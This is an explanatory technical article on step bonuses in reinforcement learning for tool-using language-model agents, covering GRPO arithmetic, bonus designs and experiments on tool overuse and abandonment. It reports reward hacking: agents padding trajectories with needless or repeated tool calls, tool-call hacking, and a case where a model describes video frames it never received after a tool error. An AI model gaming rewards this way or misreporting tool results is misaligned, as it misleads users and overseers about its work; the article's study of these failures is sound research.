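# Rewarding Language-Model Agents for Taking More Steps: Bonuses, Caps and Unnecessary Tool Calls

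## What a step bonus is and how it enters training

Developers teach language models to use tools such as search engines and code interpreters largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A step bonus is an addition to the score that either grows with the number of steps or tool calls, or rewards the model for calling a tool at all. It keeps the model working with its tools long enough to learn to use them. Because the bonus doesn't depend on whether the steps are useful, the model can also learn to take steps that don't help with the task.

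### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when another program runs it in a loop. The model writes text, and the program runs any tool call in it, appends the result, and gives the longer text back to the model. cameronrwolfe's overview *Agentic RL* describes current systems, in which the model writes each call between special markers and the closing marker halts generation so that the program can run the call. After each round the program checks whether to stop. It may stop because the model has signalled that it is done, a test has passed, or the agent has used up a preset number of rounds.

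Suppose a model with a Python interpreter is asked for the sum of the decimal digits of 2^100. The model reasons briefly and writes a call whose code adds up the digits but never prints the total. The interpreter runs the code and returns only a reminder that the output was empty, as the code tool does in *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025), a paper from Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team that presents a training recipe, SPEAR. The model sends the code again with a print statement, and the interpreter returns 115. The model gives that as its answer, and the attempt ends.

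In each turn, the model writes something, usually a tool call, and the environment returns a result. The trajectory, or rollout, is the whole record from the prompt to the final answer. Both calls in this trajectory were valid tool calls, meaning that they were well formed and ran. A call whose code referred to an undefined variable would have produced an error and been invalid. Validity doesn't depend on usefulness, so the call that printed nothing was as valid as the one that produced 115.

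Every message and every result stays in the text that the model reads at the next turn. The most text a model can take in at once is its context limit, which engineers count in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The digit-sum task uses far less than this limit, but an agent that reads web pages for thirty turns may well reach it, and the attempt then stops whether or not the model has answered.

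### Outcome reward

The simplest way to score a trajectory is with an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result. For example, a model might receive +1 for the correct answer, 115, and −1 for any other number. *Search-R1* (2025) used this kind of reward to train a model that queries a search engine over several turns, and did not score the process because doing so adds complexity. A program can compare two numbers or run software tests far more reliably than it can judge whether a search query was a good idea.

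However, an outcome reward carries no information about single steps. The digit-sum trajectory earns +1 as a whole, which does not distinguish the call that found the total from the call that printed nothing. A third call repeating the calculation would have left the score at +1. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) also observes that standard training does not penalize a needless call if the answer is right. *TACO* (2026) links this whole-trajectory credit to a tendency of trained agents to call their tools too often. Needless calls can therefore appear without any step bonus, so a trainer who finds them in a model trained with one cannot assume that the bonus caused them all.

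### How GRPO turns scores into training

Training uses scores to update the model. The most common method for agents is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) proposed as a less resource-intensive alternative to the older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO typically trains a second model, about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt should score. GRPO drops the second model and instead compares attempts at the same task with one another.

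For each task the current model makes a group of $G$ attempts, often eight or sixteen, and a checker gives each attempt a reward $R_i$. The method subtracts the group's mean reward $\bar R$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how widely the rewards spread:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma}$$

The result $\hat A_i$ is the advantage of attempt $i$, and every token the model wrote in that attempt receives this value. Training makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a stronger update when its magnitude is larger. In the digit-sum trajectory, the faulty call and the corrected call therefore receive the same reinforcement.

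If two of four attempts at the digit sum are right, and the outcome rewards are +1 and −1, the mean reward is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is right, the mean falls to −0.5 and the standard deviation to 0.87, so the right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A right attempt is therefore reinforced more strongly when fewer of the attempts succeed.

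If all four are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, consider rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If $k$ of $G$ attempts are right, the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. They prove that GRPO's update on the task is this standard deviation times the difference between the average direction that favours the right attempts and the average direction that favours the wrong ones. The standard deviation is largest when the group is evenly split and zero when it is unanimous, so a unanimous group produces no update. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight are unanimous on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates.

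### Adding the bonus

A trainer who pays for steps adds a term to the outcome reward, and often a small format reward as well, which pays the model for wrapping its reasoning and its calls in the required markers. In general form,

$$R_i = R_{\text{outcome},i} + w \cdot R_{\text{step},i} + R_{\text{format},i}$$

where $w$ is the weight on the step bonus. SPEAR uses this form, with an outcome reward of +1 or −1, a bonus of 0.1 for each turn with a valid tool call up to a cap of 1 (the cap being the most that the bonus can add to one trajectory), and 0.1 for correct format. With $w$ at 1, the digit-sum trajectory scores 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3. The same two calls followed by a wrong answer would score −0.7, and a right answer without any call 1.1.

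GRPO normalises the total, so the bonus shifts every advantage in the group. Here is the evenly split group again, with a number of valid calls for each attempt and correct format throughout:

| Answer | Valid calls | Total reward | Advantage from outcome alone | Advantage from total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1.3 | +1.00 | +1.03 |
| Right | 1 | 1.2 | +1.00 | +0.93 |
| Wrong | 5 | −0.4 | −1.00 | −0.72 |
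| Wrong | 0 | −0.9 | −1.00 | −1.24 |

Right answers still score well above wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, training now pushes harder against the attempt that never called the interpreter than against the one that called it five times, as the trainer intended. But the bonus only counts calls. It is added into a single total reward, which GRPO applies to the whole attempt, so the model gets no indication of which of the five calls was worth making.

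Suppose instead that all four attempts are right and make one, two, two and five calls. With outcome reward alone, all four advantages would be zero. With the bonus, the totals are 1.2, 1.3, 1.3 and 1.6, the mean is 1.35 and the standard deviation is 0.15. The advantages are −1.00, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67, so the attempt with five calls gets a larger advantage than any right answer in the table. Shrinking the bonus does not help. At a tenth of the weight, the differences between the totals and the standard deviation are both a tenth as large, so the advantages stay the same.

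Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive this cancellation for a different added reward, which ranks answers by patterns in the model's own uncertainty. They limited it to between −0.05 and +0.05, against answer rewards of +1 and −1, so it could never lift a response that disagreed with the group's majority answer above one that agreed. When all the answers in a group agreed, it could still produce advantages with a spread of about one. The same algebra applies to any added reward that varies within the group, including a step bonus. Gwak and Ritter point out that the size of the final change to the model also depends on safeguards such as clipping, not on the advantages alone. They also note that a unanimous group can be wrong. In that case, four wrong attempts with the same numbers of calls would receive exactly the same advantages as the four right ones.

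How much this matters depends on the variant of GRPO. Some trainers, like the variant Dr. GRPO, subtract the mean but skip the division. SPEAR's own runs also skip it and discard the quarter of groups with the smallest spread in reward. Without the division, the right attempt with five calls has an advantage of +0.25, which shrinks in proportion if the weight is smaller. DAPO discards groups with zero spread, but a step bonus gives some spread to a group whose attempts are all right or all wrong, so a filter based on total reward would keep that group. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward term separately before adding them, which gives the bonus a full-sized spread wherever the number of rewarded steps varies. Some developers of long-running agents have gone back to PPO, including the makers of GLM-5.2, whom cameronrwolfe quotes on the difficulty of comparing very long attempts as a group.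 A bonus can be added to the total reward in PPO in the same way, but the group arithmetic no longer applies.

### What the payment is for, and how it goes wrong

A step bonus is meant to keep a model using tools early in training, when it uses them badly. A model that has hardly used an interpreter writes code that fails, so its attempts with code are wrong more often than its attempts in plain text, and GRPO gives the attempts with code negative advantages. The model can then stop using the tool before it learns to use it well, which *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* reports for a run without the bonus. The problem is worse on long tasks. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), notes that the chance of finding a correct solution by luck falls exponentially with the number of steps. If a task needs ten steps and each succeeds half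 the time, about one attempt in a thousand receives the outcome reward. A step bonus gives training something to reinforce in the meantime. *R1-Searcher* (2025) addressed the same problem by training the model in two stages, first to use a retrieval system and then to answer questions correctly with it.

The model may keep taking steps just to earn the bonus. Under SPEAR's values and at full weight, the highest-scoring trajectory on any task, even one that needs no tool, is a right answer preceded by at least ten valid calls. Yang and colleagues treat such additions as reward shaping, the long-established practice of adding terms to a reward to speed up learning, and argue that each added term gives the model one more thing to exploit. In their example, an agent in a boat-racing game earned reward for collecting items as well as for winning. It circled a small area, collecting the same items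 repeatedly, and never finished the race.

This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward as written while failing at what it was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses the term only for exploits of a reward or a measurement. It distinguishes this from the broader category of specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of any objective without the intended result. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a version specific to tools called tool-call hacking, in which the agent makes well-formed calls and gets answers right, but its reasoning does not depend on what the tools return. One sign is that the agent falls into repetitive calls to a narrow set of tools. Another is that altering the search results changes neither the reasoning nor the answer. The paper defines the problem for agents rewarded only for format and answer,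 and limits it to search and retrieval because the result of running code usually feeds straight into the answer, where errors show.

A step bonus most directly encourages padding, a form of reward hacking in which the agent adds turns or tool calls that earn reward without improving the result. The clearest case is repetition. *CARE-PO* (2026) describes calls that match an earlier one in tool, arguments and result, and observes that simply counting calls does not distinguish them from productive ones. When repeated calls fill the end of a trajectory, the agent often reaches the call limit without giving an answer.

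An unnecessary tool call is not always padding. *Spurious Tool Use* defines a tool call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without it, so sending trivial arithmetic to an interpreter is unnecessary even when it works. But that call is not padding if the model would otherwise have made a mistake. The call in the digit-sum example that printed nothing is harder to classify. It earned 0.1 and contributed no information, just as a needless repeat of the finished calculation would have. Early in training, though, a trainer has good reason to reward it, since a model learns to print its results by running code that does not. A bonus that counts valid calls rewards this early mistake and the needless repeat equally.

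## Deciding whether to pay for steps at all

Whether a step bonus is worth its risks depends on what the model would do without one. When trained on outcome reward alone, some agents have stopped using their tools and others have called them more and more. A bonus counteracts the decline but worsens the overuse, so a trainer needs to know which is happening. If tool use is falling, the trainer also needs to know whether the fall reduces accuracy.

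### When the model stops using its tools

Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, started from Mini-o3, a seven-billion-parameter vision model already trained to zoom in on parts of an image. To zoom, the model makes a tool call with the coordinates of a box and receives the enlarged crop. Kim and colleagues trained it further with DAPO on 1,200 questions about spatial relations in photographs, such as which object a man is facing. They then tested it on the 5,250 multiple-choice questions in 3DSRBench, averaging accuracy over eight answers per question. Objects in this benchmark come in many sizes, so zooming helps on some questions and not on others.

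With outcome reward alone, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 59.2% while the tool-use ratio fell from about 20% to about 2%. Kim and colleagues suspect that training favours the shorter route. To zoom, the model has to place the box, read a second image and combine what it saw over several turns, while a direct answer takes one step. GRPO's bias towards short answers can't be the whole explanation, because tool use also collapsed with a version of the loss meant to reduce that bias. The small training set wasn't the cause either, since the same thing happened with 6,000 questions from another dataset, where the ratio started at about 40%.

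They also trained the same model with zooming banned throughout, and it reached 58.1% accuracy. Then they added a bonus for each attempt that answered correctly and zoomed at least once. The tool-use ratio rose to 100% and accuracy reached 59.9%. A more carefully designed reward, which shrinks as the model zooms more often on a given question and penalises calls above a limit, raised the ratio to nearly 100% within 20 training steps, again with little gain in accuracy.

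The best run had no bonus. It added an entropy term, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more possible next tokens, so that its attempts stay varied. A fixed weight on this term worked badly because a small weight did almost nothing, and larger ones could make the model mix languages and get stuck in repetitive loops. Kim and colleagues therefore switched the term on only when entropy fell below a target.

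| Training | Tool-use ratio, start to end | 3DSRBench | CV-Bench-3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Mini-o3 | about 20% | 54.5% | 77.6% |
| Outcome reward only | 20% to 2% | 59.2% | 76.7% |
| Tools banned | 0% | 58.1% | not reported |
| Tool bonus | 20% to 100% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
| Entropy term | 20% to 3% | 62.9% | 78.8% |
| Entropy term, first 60 steps only | not reported | 62.5% | not reported |
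| Entropy term, tools banned | 0% | 57.8% | not reported |

GRPO's normalisation may explain why the bonus pushed the ratio to 100%. When all eight attempts at a question are right, their rewards differ only by the bonus. If two of the eight zoomed, those two get advantages of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58, so training pushes the model to zoom on a question it can already answer without zooming.

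Most of the accuracy differences are small. The bonus run beat the outcome-only run by 0.7 points, or about 37 of 5,250 questions, and the ban lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, or about 58 questions. Kim and colleagues don't report repeated runs with different random seeds, so the variation between runs is unknown. Scoring adds more uncertainty, because a separate model reads each answer to decide which option it chose. When people checked 128 answers from each of three runs, they disagreed with that model on 2.3% for the outcome-only run, 6.25% for the bonus and 5.47% for the entropy term. These errors may partly cancel, but they are large compared with a 0.7-point gap. The bonus had no practical benefit on this benchmark. On CV-Bench-3D, a more general test of depth perception, the bonus run scored 3.1 points below the model it started from.

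The entropy run's lead of 3.7 points is harder to dismiss, but picking the peak may account for part of it, because 62.9% is the run's best score during training, while 59.2% is the level at which the outcome-only run settled. The ranking was the same with a different model and a wider set of tools on questions about medical images, where outcome reward gave 46.3%, the bonus 47.2% and the entropy term 48.8%.

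To explain why more zooming didn't help, Kim and colleagues measured how varied the attempts were. In the reasoning before each zoom, the share of distinct word sequences fell steadily in both the outcome-only and the bonus runs, and stayed higher with the entropy term. They also sampled 50 attempts per training question partway through training and measured how much the zoomed areas overlapped, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical boxes). The average overlap was 0.554 with outcome reward alone, 0.557 with the bonus and 0.494 with the entropy term. The model trained with the bonus made roughly three times as many crops per question as the outcome-only model, but they were mostly of the same places.

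Kim and colleagues interpret the tools as temporary scaffolding. They think early zooms show the model more of the image, and that it keeps what it learns after it stops zooming. Banning the tools lowered the score by 1.1 points, which is weak support for this. The entropy term is better evidence, because it helped only when the model could zoom (62.9% against 57.8% with tools banned) and kept most of its benefit when they applied it for only the first 60 steps. However, Mini-o3 already used tools in a fifth of its attempts, so the comparison doesn't show that a model that doesn't already use them would benefit from early tool use.

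Other experiments with images support the same conclusion about the bonus, but not about abandonment. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) compares training without a tool, training with a crop-and-zoom tool and outcome reward, and the latter plus a 0.1 bonus for correct answers that used the tool. Outcome reward alone did not eliminate the tool's benefit for Qwen2.5-VL, the model family Mini-o3 comes from. The bonus changed how the model called the tool but not the main result. Training reduced the harm from tool calls more reliably than it taught the model to solve questions it failed without the tool.

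Training can keep a model calling tools without a bonus. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained only for accuracy stayed near one call per question, and a reward conditioned on tool use raised this only modestly. Teaching tool use directly in a separate first stage led to three to five calls per question in the second stage, which had no bonus. The researchers interpret this as a lasting habit rather than reward hacking, but the number of calls doesn't show whether they were useful. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) traces training collapse in multi-turn tool use to credit assignment that ignores the transitions between steps, and proposes changing it. Its experiments use models of up to seven billion parameters and don't test variation between seeds.

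Abandoning a tool does more damage when the model needs it and hasn't yet learned to use it, as in SPEAR's run without a bonus. Mini-o3 had already learned to zoom and could answer most of its questions without zooming, so its falling tool-use ratio was a poor reason to start rewarding tool calls.

### When tool calls multiply

Search agents, by contrast, often learn to search more even without a bonus for it. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer factual questions with a Wikipedia search tool. The reward was 1 for an exactly correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for broken format, with nothing for searching. Over 300 GRPO training steps, searches per training batch rose from about 320 to over 370. The paper also tracked questions that the model had answered correctly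 at step 20, grouped by whether it had used zero, one or two searches. By step 240, the model searched more in all three groups and got some of the questions wrong.

An unneeded search can lead a model to a wrong answer by bringing in misleading text. In one example, the model searched for the death date of Arline Burks Gant, received passages about Barbara Stoddard Burks, considered whether the two were the same person and answered incorrectly. Without the search tool, it gave the right date from memory.

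Their remedy, AKBE, does not change the reward. For each question, the model makes sixteen attempts with search and eight without. If any attempt without search succeeds, the method picks one of those as an example to imitate. If only attempts with search succeed, it picks the successful one with the fewest searches. If every attempt fails, it picks none. A small extra loss then makes the chosen attempts more likely.

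On questions that need several facts, the smaller of the two models made 2.60 searches per question, down from 3.16 under ordinary GRPO, and its accuracy rose from 45.4% to 46.8%. On questions that need one fact, searches fell from 1.41 to 1.16 and accuracy rose from 55.0% to 55.9%. The overall accuracy gain of 1.85 points is an unweighted average over seven test sets. Accuracy rose by 4.8 points on one small set, Bamboogle, and by an average of 1.4 points on the other six. OTC-PO, a reward term that penalizes searches, cut them further, to 2.06 on the multi-fact questions, but accuracy fell to 41.3%.

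AKBE needs the successful searches in its examples. When Chen and colleagues kept only the examples without search, accuracy dropped to 43.6%, below ordinary GRPO. AKBE's test of what the model knows is lenient, since one correct answer in eight is enough. Early in training, 18% of the questions that passed did so with exactly one. Chen and colleagues rely on the low weight of the extra loss to limit the harm from such lucky guesses.

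Calls rose more steeply in a maths experiment in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), where Zeng, You and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to solve problems with a Python interpreter. Under outcome reward, its calls on competition problems rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. Accuracy also rose sharply, so some of the extra calls may have been useful. But when Zeng and colleagues continued training with a small penalty per call, the average across three test sets fell from 5.1 calls to 1.7 and accuracy fell by only 1.1 points, so most of the calls were dispensable.

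An increase in tool calls can also be healthy. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a model's average number of working calls on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, from under one per attempt to about one, while accuracy improved.

*Spurious Tool Use* studies a narrower problem, in which something irrelevant in the prompt triggers the call. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions, which benefit from search, and 500 maths questions, which benefit from Python. In each run they attached a meaningless cue to one of the two sets, such as a fake web-index label on the factual questions. After 30 steps of GRPO with that label, the model's search rate on school maths problems was 40.1% when the label was added and 0.9% on the same problems without it. A control model trained without cues kept its search rate below 4% on all the maths tests. Outcome reward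 by itself therefore produced little general overuse in this short experiment.

Cues that suggested code had almost no effect on factual questions. The researchers link this to what the model had learned, since its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions during training but barely changed on maths. The model seems to associate a cue with a tool only once it can use that tool well. The cue also had to be a reliable signal in training. One cue had an effect of 11.7 points on the harder maths set when 80% of its appearances came with factual questions, but no effect at 70%. These results come from one seed per run.

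To suppress these searches, the researchers had another model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each call was necessary. The judge receives the question, the tool and the input to the call, but not the result. A correct answer earns 1 and each unnecessary call reduces the reward by 0.5, so a correct answer with two unnecessary calls earns the same as a wrong answer with none. Search rates on the maths problems fell to 0.3% or less, and accuracy stayed close to the control's. However, the reported tests of this reward use only maths problems, which don't need search, so a model that had stopped searching altogether would have passed them too.

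### What decides the direction

Zeng and colleagues give a condition for when a tool call is worth making. Let $P_{\text{tool}}$ and $P_{\text{mem}}$ be the chances of a correct answer with and without the tool, $R$ the reward for a correct answer, $\Delta C$ the additional cost of using the tool, and $\lambda$ the weight that the trainer puts on cost. The call is worthwhile if

$$P_{\text{tool}} - P_{\text{mem}} > \frac{\lambda}{R}\,\Delta C$$

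Outcome reward sets $\lambda$ to zero, so even a gain of a hundredth of a percentage point in success rate justifies a call. This fits the rising number of calls in search and code. It also fits models abandoning a tool, because training responds to the model's current success rate with the tool, not the rate it could reach with practice.

A step bonus lowers the threshold below zero, so a call can raise the expected reward even if it makes a correct answer less likely. With SPEAR's values, a correct answer scores 2 more than a wrong one and a valid call earns 0.1, so a call raises the expected reward as long as it lowers the chance of a correct answer by less than 5 percentage points. This is useful while the model is still learning to use the tool, but harmful once it has learned, because the bonus keeps rewarding calls that make the answers slightly worse.

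### Check how training scores attempts that run too long

Sometimes tool use falls because of a detail in the training code. An agent that reaches its turn or context limit gives no final answer, and the simplest code scores the attempt as wrong. Attempts that use tools are longer and hit these limits more often, so training ends up penalizing tool use by accident.

Suppose a model attempts one question four times, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. It answers directly twice and is right once. It uses a tool in the other two attempts, finishing one with the right answer and running out of turns in the other. Each pair of attempts has advantages of +1 and −1, so training favors neither approach, even though the only tool attempt that finished was correct.

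Mini-o3's developers dealt with this by masking over-long attempts. They trained with a limit of only six turns, and without masking, training would have taught the model to stop early. *Video-o3* (2026), which applies the same method to long videos, gives the formula. Each attempt gets a mask $M_i$, equal to 1 if it stayed within both the turn limit and the context limit and 0 if it exceeded either, and training uses the masked advantage

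$$A'_i = M_i \cdot A_i$$

In the example, the attempt that ran out of turns now has an advantage of 0, so it doesn't push the model towards or away from the tool. The update averages over the three attempts that finished. In this formula, the cut-off attempt's reward still counts in the group's mean and standard deviation, so it still affects the other attempts' advantages.

Masking doesn't guarantee that the model keeps using its tools. Kim and colleagues used masking in the runs where tool use fell to 2%. Masking also removes the negative update that an agent would otherwise receive for padding its work until it hits the limit without answering. A trainer who rewards steps therefore has to detect such attempts some other way.

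### A decision procedure

1. Find out how the training code scores attempts that hit a limit. If it counts them as failures, mask them and run the training again before considering a bonus.
2. Train for a short period on outcome reward alone. Log the tool-use ratio and the number of valid calls separately for each kind of task, because an overall average can hide a rise on tasks that don't need the tool.
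3. Measure whether the tool helps. The evaluation in *PRIOR* (2026) is a convenient model: it tests each model once with its tools and once with the tool descriptions removed. If the model is still bad at using the tool, this comparison will understate the tool's value, so also test a stronger model that can use it.
4. If calls are rising, don't add a bonus. If accuracy is rising with them, leave the reward alone. If it isn't, look for unnecessary calls, for example by comparing attempts with and without the tool as AKBE does.
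5. If tool use is falling and the tool doesn't improve accuracy even in capable hands, let it fall.
6. If tool use is falling and the tool would help, the model is probably giving up before it has learned, and this is the case for a bonus. Compare the bonus with an entropy term and with a first stage that teaches tool use directly. Judge all three on held-out accuracy over several seeds, since a tool-use ratio of 100% is easy to buy.

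## Choosing what to count and when to pay

A trainer who uses a bonus has to choose what it counts and whether the agent loses it for a wrong answer. To judge any design, it helps to ask how much reward one more call adds and what the easiest way is to collect the bonus without working on the task. In the formulas below, $B$ is the bonus for one trajectory, $b$ the reward per unit counted, $T$ the number of turns, $v$ the number of valid calls, $n$ the number of calls of any kind and $C$ the cap.

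### Counting turns or valid calls

The simplest bonus pays for every turn:

$$B = b\,T$$

A turn counts whenever the environment replies, even with an error message. Every further turn earns $b$ whatever it contains, so the easiest way to collect the bonus is to repeat the same broken call. The bonus encourages the model to continue but not to correct its syntax.

SPEAR's bonus counts valid calls up to a cap:

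$$B = \min(b\,v,\; C)$$

If a failed call earns nothing, a model that sends broken code gains by fixing it. But the easiest way to earn the bonus is to make a call that always runs, such as a one-line program that prints a constant, or an exact copy of the previous call. SPEAR counts turns that contain a valid call, so the model can't reach the cap by making ten calls in one turn, though it can still spread ten trivial calls over ten turns. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* acknowledges that its clipping may not suit every kind of agent task, and suggests rewarding each step for how logically the agent's reasoning and action fit together. That would separate useful calls from filler, but it needs a judge, whereas the interpreter alone can check validity.

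### Paying once for any tool use

A bonus can instead depend on whether the model used a tool at all. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to zoom in on parts of an image with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{format}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{acc}} > 0]\; R_{\text{tool}}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{tool}}$ is a bonus for zooming at least once, whose size the paper doesn't state. In early attempts, the model tended not to zoom and often chose poor regions, which led to low rewards and unstable training.

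The model gets the whole bonus for its first zoom, so this design does not reward long trajectories. The model can most easily get the bonus by cropping any part of the image, or all of it, and then giving the answer it would have given anyway.

Over 80 training steps, the number of zooms rose, stayed high until about step 45 and then fell, while the zoomed areas continued to overlap well with the correct regions. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to zoom only when it needs to. The bonus can't explain changes in the number of zooms beyond the first, since it is the same for one zoom as for six, the maximum. Once every attempt in a group zooms, all the right answers get the same bonus, and GRPO's normalisation cancels it.

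*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) repeated this training with the released code and tested the resulting model with and without its tool. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the model scored 85.5% with the tool and 83.3% without it, a gap of about four of the 191 questions. On HR-Bench, which uses even larger images, the tool lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 71.5% at 4K resolution and raised it from 68.9% to 69.9% at 8K. The model's accuracy depended very little on zooming at test time.

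Kim and colleagues used this same bonus in the run that raised tool use to 100%, and they measured a possible side effect. The model's written reasoning grew shorter throughout training, whereas with outcome reward alone it settled at around 130 tokens. They suspect that the model cut its reasoning short to get to the tool call, as one would expect if it had learned the easiest way to earn the bonus.

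### Paying until tool use reaches a target

In *Pixel Reasoner*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted a bonus that would stop automatically. Their model, also built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, can zoom in on images and select frames from videos. They began with the constraints that at least a share $H$ of the attempts at each question should use one of these operations and that no attempt should use more than $N$ operations.

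The textbook way to turn constraints into a reward is to subtract a multiple of each violation. Su and colleagues found two faults with it here. It would pay the model for using fewer operations than the limit allows. It would also add the same amount to every attempt at a question, because the share describes the whole group, so it would not reward the attempts that had used the tool. In GRPO such a term would have no effect at all, since subtracting the group mean removes anything that all the attempts have in common. They therefore clipped both terms at zero and paid the first only to attempts that used an operation:

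$$R = r + \alpha \max(H - \rho,\, 0)\, u + \beta \min(N - n,\, 0)$$

$r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\rho$ is the share of attempts at the question that used an operation, and $u$ is 1 if this attempt used one and 0 otherwise. Training used eight attempts per question, with $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.05$, $H = 0.3$ and $N = 1$. If one attempt in eight zooms, it gets a bonus of 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.125) = 0.0875. If two zoom, each gets 0.025, and if three or more do, none gets a bonus. Every operation after the first lowers the attempt's reward by 0.05.

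The bonus is meant to free the model from what Su and colleagues call a learning trap. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly in 23.2% of attempts when it used an operation and in 49.5% when it reasoned in text, so outcome reward would discourage it from practising operations. Su and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 7,500 worked examples, 5,500 of which used operations. Some examples included a deliberate mistake, such as a crop of the wrong area, followed by a correction.

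Without the bonus, the share of attempts that used operations fell from about 55% to zero within 240 steps of reinforcement learning. With the bonus, it fell for about 50 steps, stayed level for about 150, and then rose to around 80% as the model's accuracy with operations caught up with its accuracy in text. The bonus is zero on any question where tool use is above 30%, so most of this rise must have come from the outcome reward. The run with the bonus scored 2.5 points higher on average across four benchmarks.

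The formula also suggests why the target didn't limit tool use when Kim and colleagues trained Mini-o3 with this reward. $H$ is only a minimum. Below it, the bonus favours attempts that zoom. Above it, nothing favours attempts that don't, and the penalty starts only at the second zoom. Since one model answers all the questions, the updates from questions with little zooming probably increase zooming on the others too. The target therefore limits how long the bonus applies, but not how much the model ends up using the tool.

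The easiest way to earn this bonus is with a single operation, even one that fails. Su and colleagues observed this when they left the mistakes and corrections out of the worked examples. During reinforcement learning, this model used operations more often and a growing share of them failed, but it could still reach right answers by reasoning in text. They describe this as reward hacking, since the model earned the bonus for the failed operation and the outcome reward for an answer that did not use it. In one transcript, a request for video frames returns an error, and the model describes the frames as if it had received them. This model scored below the run without the bonus on all four benchmarks, although it had also started from weaker examples. Giving the bonus only for operations that run would prevent this, but a model could still earn it with one pointless crop.

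### Averaging the quality of calls

Song, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AdaReasoner*, trained vision models to use seven tools, including a cropper, a text reader and a path-finding program. Their reward scores each call and takes the mean:

$$R = F\left(\lambda_{\text{tool}}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i + \lambda_{\text{acc}}\,A\right)$$

$F$ is 1 if every turn has the correct format and 0 otherwise, so a single formatting error reduces the whole reward to zero. $A$ is the reward for a correct answer, which is 1 in the main text and 4 in the appendix. The score $s_i$ ranges from 0 to 4. A call earns one point for correct markers, one for naming a tool that exists, up to one for the share of parameter names that are correct, and up to one for the share of parameter values that are valid.

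If the mean score so far is $\bar s$, another call with score $s$ changes it by

$$\frac{s - \bar s}{n+1}$$

Another call therefore raises the reward only if it scores above the average of the earlier calls, and after one perfect call, no further call can raise it. The easiest way to get the full reward is to make one perfectly formed call, whether or not its result matters to the question.

Averaging call scores lets a model partly offset a bad call by repeating a good one. For example, scores of 3 and 4 average 3.5, and two more repeats of the good call raise the average to 3.75. Averaging also discourages a model whose calls have all been perfect from trying a tool it doesn't yet know well, since another call could lower its average but not raise it.

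After training, the model called the path-finding program more than once per question on puzzles that required a safe route across a grid. When it only had to check whether a given route was safe, its use of the program fell towards zero. Song and colleagues attribute this fall to the model receiving no reward for using the program on route checks. By their formula, however, a well-formed call earns the same score on either task, so the model more likely dropped the calls because they reduced its accuracy. When they gave the program to a version of the model that had not trained with it, accuracy on route checks fell from 94.2% to 80.0%. Because the scores were averaged, the model could drop these calls without losing reward as long as its remaining calls were good, whereas a bonus per valid call would have given it a reason to keep them.

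Song and colleagues also tested how often models called tools when the tool definitions were new. On V\*, DeepEyes made 0.02 calls per question and Pixel Reasoner 0.26, although Pixel Reasoner had used operations in 79% of its V\* answers in its developers' own evaluation. AdaReasoner, which was trained with randomised tool names and reworded descriptions, made 1.47. The first two models had learned to call particular tools under particular descriptions. AdaReasoner's more general habit brought only a small gain in accuracy on this benchmark, to 70.7% from DeepEyes's 67.5%, a difference of six questions.

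### Paying only for right answers

Any of these bonuses can be unconditional or conditional on a right answer. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, the bonus $b$ is 0.1 for using a tool, and the model succeeds with probability $q$ without the tool and $p$ with it. An unconditional bonus makes the call worthwhile if

$$p > q - b$$

and a conditional one if

$$p > \frac{q}{1+b}$$

With the unconditional bonus, a tool call can lower the chance of success by up to 10 percentage points without reducing the expected reward, however hard the question is. With the conditional bonus, the limit depends on how often the model answers correctly without the tool. It is 0.9 points if the model is right 10% of the time, 4.5 points at 50%, and 8.2 points at 90%. The conditional bonus therefore protects accuracy well on hard questions but hardly at all on easy ones, where the model is least likely to need a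 tool.

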